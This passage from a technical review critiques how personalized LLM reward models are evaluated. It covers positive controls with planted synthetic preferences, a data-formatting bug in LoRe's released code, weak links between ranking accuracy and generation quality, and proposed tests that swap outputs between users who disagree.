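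The population direction didn't work as well across datasets. The direction from PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the base model's 63.6%. So "shared" here means shared within one dataset, and may partly reflect that dataset's instructions, its prompts or the LLMs that wrote its responses. Community Alignment's own direction scored 70.5% in the same comparison, which used a separate fit. That is several points above its score in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why.

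### Why a null result needs a positive control

A personal contribution of zero can mean either that the users' choices contain no learnable personal pattern or that the method missed one because of too little data, a poorly chosen penalty or an error that mixed up the users. A positive control helps distinguish these cases. The evaluator plants a known preference in the data, runs the same analysis and checks whether the analysis finds it.

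In the first control, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 synthetic users, each of whom likes some concepts and dislikes others from a set of ten, mostly about style. An LLM wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, and the users made 14,400 choices between pairs of these responses. Each user's choices follow a known direction in the embedding space, so the researchers could also score the pairs with that direction, which they call the oracle.

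| Direction used to score a user's pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base reward model | 48.0% |
| One global direction | 52.2% |
| The user's own fitted direction | 91.1% |
| The user's true direction (oracle) | 100% |

The own-other gap was 33 points on this split and averaged 40 points over four seeds. RBD can find personal preferences of this kind, so a basic programming error probably doesn't explain the null result on real data.

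The synthetic task is much easier than the real one, though. The users make no mistakes, the researchers left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent, and every preference has exactly the linear form that RBD assumes. Each user also made 240 choices on average, about as many as in Community Alignment but far more than in PRISM. Even so, the method was poor at telling users apart. In a version of this test that varied how different the users were, only about half of the fitted directions were closer to their own user's true direction than to any other user's.

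The second control, which is closer to real conditions, uses PRISM's own response embeddings and 15 pairs per user. The researchers divided the users into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction. In each pair, they replaced the difference between the two responses along that direction with one that favored the group's preference. The table shows the results for a randomly chosen direction. A strength of 0.5 means the inserted difference is half as long as the typical difference between two response embeddings.

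| Planted strength | Fitted model | User's own direction | Global direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 87.7% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 82.6% | 89.8% | 53.2% |

The fitted model's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, while the global direction's accuracy did not improve because the two groups have opposite preferences. Directions for confident and fluent writing gave nearly the same results. Fifteen pairs per user are therefore enough to detect a strong preference.

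But a planted preference of strength 0.5 is very strong. If an embedding difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its typical size along a random direction would be 1/64 of its length, and the planted difference is about 32 times that. Real embeddings aren't spread evenly, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a real person's taste for shorter answers could easily be much weaker. The published results include no strength between 0 and 0.5, so we don't know where detection starts to fail. An evaluator should plant weaker and weaker preferences until the method misses them. The null result can then be reported as a limit, meaning that any personal preference stronger than the weakest planted one the method detected would have shown up.

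### The formatting fault in LoRe's code

The results in *LoRe* look very different from RBD's. LoRe scored 71.0% on PRISM, 8.5 points higher than a global model trained on the same frozen embeddings, and did equally well on known and new users.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code, held-out accuracy was about 98%. They traced the high accuracy to the preprocessing, which stored the chosen response as a string and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. After they formatted both as strings and dropped 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because they had no rejected response, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the base reward model.

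They found a second error in the same code. It had failed to load the layer that produces the score, so the direction meant to represent the pretrained reward model came from an unrelated internal layer. A comparison with that direction would not measure improvement over the actual pretrained model.

This account comes from Eldagla and colleagues and their correspondence with LoRe's developers. The main text of the April 2025 version of the LoRe paper doesn't discuss the formatting fault. The 98% comes from the rerun, so the fault's effect on the published 71.0% remains unclear. A global model could detect brackets just as easily as LoRe, yet the paper's global model scored only 62.5%. The published experiments may have used a different version of the code, or prepared the data differently for different models.

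Several simple checks would have exposed the fault in the released code:

- Read a few pairs exactly as the model receives them. The brackets are visible immediately.
- Give every user the average weights. Brackets mark the rejected response for everyone, so accuracy would stay near 98%, which shows that the gain isn't personal.
- Train a global model on the same formatted text. It would also score near 98%.
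- Compare the score with the consistency ceiling. The small study of repeated choices described earlier implies a ceiling of about 80%, so 98% on real people should raise suspicion.
- Randomly swap the chosen and rejected labels in the raw data, then rerun everything. Accuracy should drop to 50%, but with this fault it would stay near 98% because the brackets follow the label.

Eldagla and colleagues ran the last check, a random-label control, on their own model, and accuracy fell to about 50% on both datasets. But this control misses the fault if the evaluator swaps the labels only after computing the embeddings, because the brackets then no longer follow the label. Testing on new users or new prompts also misses it, since their rejected responses have brackets too.

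Two later studies repeated the comparison between LoRe and a global model. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, used frozen embeddings like those in the original experiments, while Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model. The table shows LoRe's lead over the global model in percentage points, averaged over known and new users.

| Study | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 choices per known user | TL;DR, 150 choices per known user | PersonalLLM, most diverse users |
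|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LoRe* | +8.5 | +5.6 | +2.8 | +7.4 |
| Cai and colleagues | −1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | −0.1 | +1.8 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The lead on PRISM disappears in both studies. The formatting fault may not be the only reason for such differences. On PersonalLLM, for example, Lee and colleagues' global model scored 90.4%, compared with 86.4% in the LoRe paper. This 4-point difference accounts for almost half of the change in LoRe's lead there.

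### How far the null result extends

Eldagla and colleagues caution that their result concerns what RBD can recover and doesn't show that individual preferences are absent. The most important limitation is probably the representation, because all their experiments use one frozen backbone trained to give each response a single score for everyone. Little in that training objective favors preserving features on which people disagree. If the backbone's embedding barely distinguishes a warm tone from a neutral one, no choice of weights can recover a user's taste for warmth.

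The linear form also limits which preferences RBD can represent. A user might want short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions. RBD can capture this only if the embedding already contains a direction that combines length with question type.

PRISM has a median of only 15 held-out pairs per user, so individual accuracies are very noisy. The average is less affected, because with 15,754 pairs in total the margin on overall accuracy is about ±0.8 points if the choices are independent. The shortage of data for fitting each user's deviation matters more, since PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per user as the Community Alignment sample. That shortage could explain the null result on PRISM, but it is a less convincing explanation for Community Alignment, where even users with over 200 pairs showed no gain.

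The accuracies are also computed over all held-out pairs together, so this experiment could miss a small gain on contested pairs. An evaluator could check for such a gain by scoring Community Alignment's contested pairs separately. Keeping only English data may also have removed some of the disagreement between countries that the dataset was meant to capture.

### Did other studies with gains on PRISM remove the user?

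Several studies report that a personalized model beats a global one on PRISM. These gains would contradict the null result only if they came from information about the individual. The best test is to remove that information or replace it with another user's.

| Study | Lead over a global model on PRISM | User information removed or replaced? |
|---|---|---|
| *LoRe* | 8.5 points | Not in its main results |
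| Cai and colleagues | 0.5 points | Not in its tabulated ablations |
| Lee and colleagues | 1.7 points | No |
| *P-GenRM* | 2.0 points | Partly, with similar users' preferences |

On PRISM, RBD's population direction scored 63.3% and the base reward model scored 59.0%. Learning what the users share therefore added 4.3 points, which is more than any of these leads except LoRe's.

Cai and colleagues propose Meta Reward Modeling, which starts every user with the same weights on two shared scoring functions, then adjusts those weights to fit each user's choices. Training optimizes the starting weights so that they work well after a small adjustment. The method scored 64.9% on PRISM, compared with 64.4% for the global model. A version built on newer embeddings scored 65.3%, but the global model appears to have used the older ones, so part of that lead may come from the embeddings.

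The researchers ran ablations that removed, one at a time, the search for good starting weights, the extra emphasis on hard-to-predict users, and the shared scoring functions. They didn't score users with the starting weights alone, though the model makes this easy. The adjustment to those weights for each user may be very small. The paper describes a single step on PRISM with a learning rate of 0.001. With Adam, the optimizer it names, a first step at that rate moves each weight by about 0.001, which would change few rankings unless the starting weights are also tiny.

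However, the method's accuracy for new users rose as they supplied more examples, which suggests that the adjustment does something useful. Replacing each new user's examples with someone else's would show whether the improvement depends on the examples being the user's own.

Cai and colleagues also found that most existing personalized methods barely improved on the global model. For instance, the fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe and the global model both scored 64.4% on PRISM. The researchers attribute the small gains to the small amount of data per user.

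Lee and colleagues' method, Variational Reward Factorization, infers a range of plausible preferences from a user's past choices and converts it into weights on shared scoring functions. It scored 61.8% on PRISM, compared with 60.1% for their global model. In their ablations, removing either of two loss terms lowered accuracy to 58.2%, below the global model. Since changes to the training loss can move accuracy by more than 3 points, the 1.7-point gain over the global model isn't good evidence that the user's data caused the improvement.

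Another result from Lee and colleagues suggests that much of the benefit is shared across users. Among new PRISM users, the method's lead over its closest competitor, PAL, was largest (1.9 points) when each user supplied only one past choice, which reveals very little about a person. Lee and colleagues plausibly attribute this lead to the method's use of patterns common to many users. If so, the method is making better guesses about people in general.

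Of these studies, only *P-GenRM* came close to a swap, in the test with similar users' preferences described earlier.

Nonlinear models such as Variational Preference Learning (VPL) need the same test because of the posterior collapse described earlier. In Kim and Kim's plots of VPL's user vectors, users with different preferences formed separate clusters on the simple Pets data. On more complex data derived from UltraFeedback, with two or four types of user, all users fell into a single cluster.

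In LoRe and in the method of Lee and colleagues, an evaluator can replace each user's weights with the average over known users. In Meta Reward Modeling, the evaluator can skip the per-user adjustment. In VPL, an average vector may be unlike any that the model saw in training, so it's safer to retrain the model with the same constant vector for everyone.

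## Whether better ranking leads to better personalized responses

Every test so far measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses. But users see the responses a system generates, and a reward model can rank a user's held-out pairs well without helping the system generate responses that user prefers.

### How accurate ranking can fail

Suppose an LLM writes 16 explanations of why the sky is blue, and the system shows Ana the one her reward model scores highest. The model ranks 15 of them exactly as she would but puts her least favorite first, perhaps because it has an odd feature that never appeared in training. The model ranks 105 of the 120 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%, but Ana sees the response she likes least.

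A held-out test could easily miss this error. It usually has only a few pairs of responses per prompt, often written by other LLMs, so it covers a tiny part of what the system could write. Picking the highest-scoring response also tends to select responses that the reward model overrates.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. A perfect score on a finite test set doesn't guarantee correct ranking of all outputs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its general benchmark predicted best-of-N performance well, but high accuracy wasn't enough for reinforcement learning to work well.

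Reward-guided decoding creates a further difficulty, because the reward model influences each token (a word or part of a word) as the LLM writes. In a version called ARGS, the LLM proposes its most likely next tokens, and the system picks the token v with the highest

score(v) = log π(v | x, text so far) + λ · r(v | x, text so far, u).

Here π is the LLM's probability for the token, r is the reward for user u, and λ is the reward's weight. The reward model has to score unfinished text, although it is usually trained on complete responses. "Sunlight scatters off air molecules" could begin a two-sentence answer or a full page, so these words don't show whether Ana, who likes short answers, will like the result.

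### Policy accuracy

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether accurate reward models work well in reward-guided decoding. They chose reward-guided decoding because training a separate LLM for each user costs too much and, in their view, best-of-N is too slow.

They define policy accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the score used to guide generation is higher for the response the user chose. ("Policy" means the LLM that writes the responses.) For a complete response y, that score is the sum over its tokens:

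s(y) = Σ [ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + λ · r(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, u) ].

The experiments used three datasets, with one small reward-model backbone for each and LLMs of several sizes. The third dataset, Pref-LaMP, is their own.

| Dataset | Training users | New users (average choices each) | Reward model size | LLM sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 10 | 31 (100) | 135M | 135M, 360M, 1.7B |
| PRISM | 1,232 | 139 (14.5) | 0.5B | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B |
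| Pref-LaMP | 485 | 126 (49.2) | 0.5B | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B |

The next table shows some of the 1.7-billion-parameter LLM's TL;DR results for new users. GenARM is a user-blind reward model trained to score individual tokens.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Global reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
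| Variational Preference Learning | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| LLM without a reward model | – | 64.6% |

LoRe was the only method with higher policy accuracy than the LLM alone. The separate networks ranked pairs better than the global model but had lower policy accuracy. Across the three LLM sizes, Kendall's τ between ranking accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31. This statistic is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are exact opposites and about 0 if they are unrelated.

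The correlation is weak, but only eight methods had both accuracies. With so few, τ has a standard error of about 0.29 even when there is no relationship, so the results are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The comparison with the LLM alone is also flawed, because the guided score is a sum over tokens while the score for the LLM alone is an average per token. A sum tends to favor short responses because each log-probability is negative.

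On PRISM, Rezk and colleagues found that Variational Preference Learning was 9.5 points behind the global model in reward-model accuracy but had the highest policy accuracy. This reversal is based on only 139 test pairs, one per new user, because policy accuracy takes a lot of compute to measure. The method's largest lead over the global model was 1.9 points, which is fewer than three pairs, and it was slightly behind with the two largest LLMs.

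The reward-model accuracies on all of the new users' PRISM test pairs are more reliable. The global model, which ignores the user, scored 64.5%, higher than the best personalized method at 62.7%.

### Comparing output with what users wrote

Policy accuracy still uses existing responses, so it doesn't measure what the LLM would write. Pref-LaMP tests this by having the system write a title for the abstract of a researcher's paper. The evaluator then compares that title with the researcher's own using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words they share.

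The dataset also has pairs of titles for testing reward models. In each pair, the chosen title is the author's, and the rejected one comes from a paper with a similar abstract. Rezk and colleagues first tried using LLM-written titles as the rejected ones, but simple classifiers could recognize them.

The table compares reward-model accuracy with ROUGE-1 on a 100-point scale. The last two methods use no reward model. They put eight of the user's past preferences in the LLM's prompt, either chosen at random or retrieved for the new abstract.

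| Method | Reward-model accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Global reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 35.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 43.6% | 31.0 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
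| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The global model and LoRe differ by 19 points in reward-model accuracy but have the same ROUGE-1 at every size. Of the two versions of LoRe, the one that ranks pairs better produces worse titles. Across all methods, reward-model accuracy and ROUGE-1 were slightly negatively correlated.

The close scores of LoRe and the global model suggest that the rewards had little effect on which tokens the system picked. If so, this form of guidance was weak, and the experiment can't show which reward model would help more under stronger guidance.

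The ranking test also has little to do with personal taste. A title from another paper usually fits the abstract less well no matter who reads it, which probably explains why a user-blind model scores 85%. Word overlap is only a rough guide to preference, because authors might like a title quite different from the one they wrote.

Retrieved examples gave the best titles with the 3B and 7B LLMs, and beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points with the 7B LLM. With the two LLMs smaller than 3B, they did worse than the global reward model. Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieved examples over published personalized reward models for LLMs with at least 3 billion parameters.

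This is good evidence that examples help larger LLMs write titles, but weaker evidence of personalization, because the examples also show what academic titles look like, and retrieved ones may share technical vocabulary with the new paper. Retrieving equally similar examples from other authors would show how much of the gain depends on the user.

Rezk and colleagues also show why a reward model shouldn't score output that it helped to produce. With the 3B LLM, GenARM scored the titles it had guided higher than the LLM's unguided titles 100% of the time, but the guided titles' ROUGE-1 was 1.6 points lower.

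### The downstream test in Personalized RewardBench

Ma and colleagues tested whether accuracy on their benchmark, Personalized RewardBench, predicts how well a reward model improves an LLM's responses. They used each of six off-the-shelf reward models to select the best of 16 responses from a 0.5-billion-parameter LLM and, separately, to train that LLM with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger LLM then judged how well each response met the asker's rubric.

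The table ranks the six models by average benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the resulting responses.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, is 0.257 for best-of-16 and 0.371 for PPO. It is between 0.03 and 0.14 for the two parts of Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench. Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark reliably predicts how a reward model will steer an LLM.

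Six models are too few to support that conclusion. If the benchmark ranking were random, a correlation of at least 0.257 would occur 33% of the time, and one of at least 0.371 would occur 25% of the time. To be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, the correlation would have to be at least 0.83. Removing just one model, InternLM2-1.8B, would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90. There's no good reason to exclude it, but a result that depends this much on one model could be very different with six others. The models also come from only two families, so they provide less independent evidence than six unrelated models would.

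Ma and colleagues respond that they estimated each model's accuracy from 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject area, which gives 95% intervals of about ±3 points. These intervals show how much a model's accuracy might change with different test pairs. But the correlation is calculated from only six reward models, and measuring their accuracies more precisely wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how it might change with different models. The intervals don't settle the ranking either, since the average accuracies of Skywork-1B and Skywork-3B differ by only 0.1 points.

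More importantly, this experiment doesn't test personalization, because the reward models received no user profile. A high correlation would show that the benchmark identifies reward models that are useful for everyone.

All six reward models improved the LLM's average score with best-of-16, but two of them lowered it with PPO. The LLM trained with Skywork-8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society questions, compared with about 0.14 on each before training. One likely reason for the drops is that Ma and colleagues removed the usual penalty that keeps the trained LLM close to the original.

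### Exchanging outputs between users who disagree

To find out whether a system produces personalized responses, an evaluator should generate responses for two users who disagree and ask both users to judge both responses:

1. Choose users whose past choices conflict, such as Ana and Ben, and new prompts on which the conflict should matter.
2. Generate one response with Ana's context and one with Ben's, keeping the LLM and all settings the same.
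3. Show both responses to both users in random order, without revealing which is whose.
4. Count how often users prefer the response generated for them, with ties counted as half.

A system that improves responses for everyone without personalizing them scores about 50% on this test, as a user-blind model does on discordant-user accuracy. Unlike discordant-user accuracy, this test uses new responses, and the users themselves judge them.

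The evaluator should add a third response from the same system with a global reward model. Like the own-none gap, comparing a user's personalized response with this generic one shows whether the user benefits from personalization. Ana might prefer the response personalized for her to the one for Ben, but like the generic one just as much.

If the true rate is 60%, about 200 independent judgments give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. One person's judgments aren't independent, so it's better to recruit many people than to ask a few for many judgments each.

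Simulated users aren't a good substitute for real ones. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o play each participant in a study of four LLMs. The simulations reproduced the overall ranking of the LLMs but predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own repeated judgments did. Giving a judge the user's profile creates another problem. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that showing a judge the user's true profile reduced its preference for responses written without the profile from 62.5% to 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed only 57% of this shift, so the rest apparently didn't depend on having the right profile.

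### What studies with real users have found

No published study appears to have given real users who disagree each other's personalized responses. Most studies compare a personalized response with a generic one. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), for example, participants preferred the personalized assistant's response in 62% of comparisons, but they might have liked a response personalized for someone else just as much. *FocusGen* (2026), which generates images for 27 participants, acknowledges this problem. Without a comparison across personas, its test can't distinguish images that fit the person better from images that are better in general.

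The human part of *PRISM-X* is much larger and has a better baseline. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to talk to four LLMs without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model, one received a description of the participant in its prompt, one was fine-tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, and one was fine-tuned with a learned vector for each participant. People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the individual vectors added only a marginal gain over pooled preferences. Some participants' tastes may have changed in two years, which would reduce that gain. Each participant has a vector, so the researchers could run an exchange by giving the model another participant's vector.

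Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, measured both ranking accuracy and users' reactions to new output. Their model predicts a new user's choices between app screens by weighting the choices of earlier users. A user-blind version, which weights all earlier users equally, was 61.1% accurate. Using eight choices from the new user raised accuracy to 62.1%. In a separate study, 12 new users saw screens that the model had picked from 16 candidates, and preferred them to the alternatives 60% of the time. When an LLM picked from the same candidates after reading the user's written preferences, users preferred its picks 51% of the time. This study did not test the equal-weight version, so the model's success may come mostly from what earlier users had in common.

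The closest experiment to an exchange is a small school study reported in *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi, 2024). GPT-4 wrote a profile of each of 23 pupils from four choices the pupil had made between science texts. Twelve pupils then chose between a generic text and one rewritten to suit their profile, and picked the rewritten text in 15 of 24 choices. The other eleven chose between a generic text and one rewritten for the opposite of their profile, and picked the rewritten text in 8 of 22 choices.

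The difference of 26 percentage points is in the expected direction, and rewriting alone can't easily explain it because both groups saw rewritten texts. But the margin of error is about ±28 points even if all the choices were independent, and the published one-sided p-value is 0.059. The opposite profile also describes an artificial pupil rather than a real classmate. A larger study could repeat the procedure but have each pupil choose between a text written for them and one written for a classmate with different preferences.
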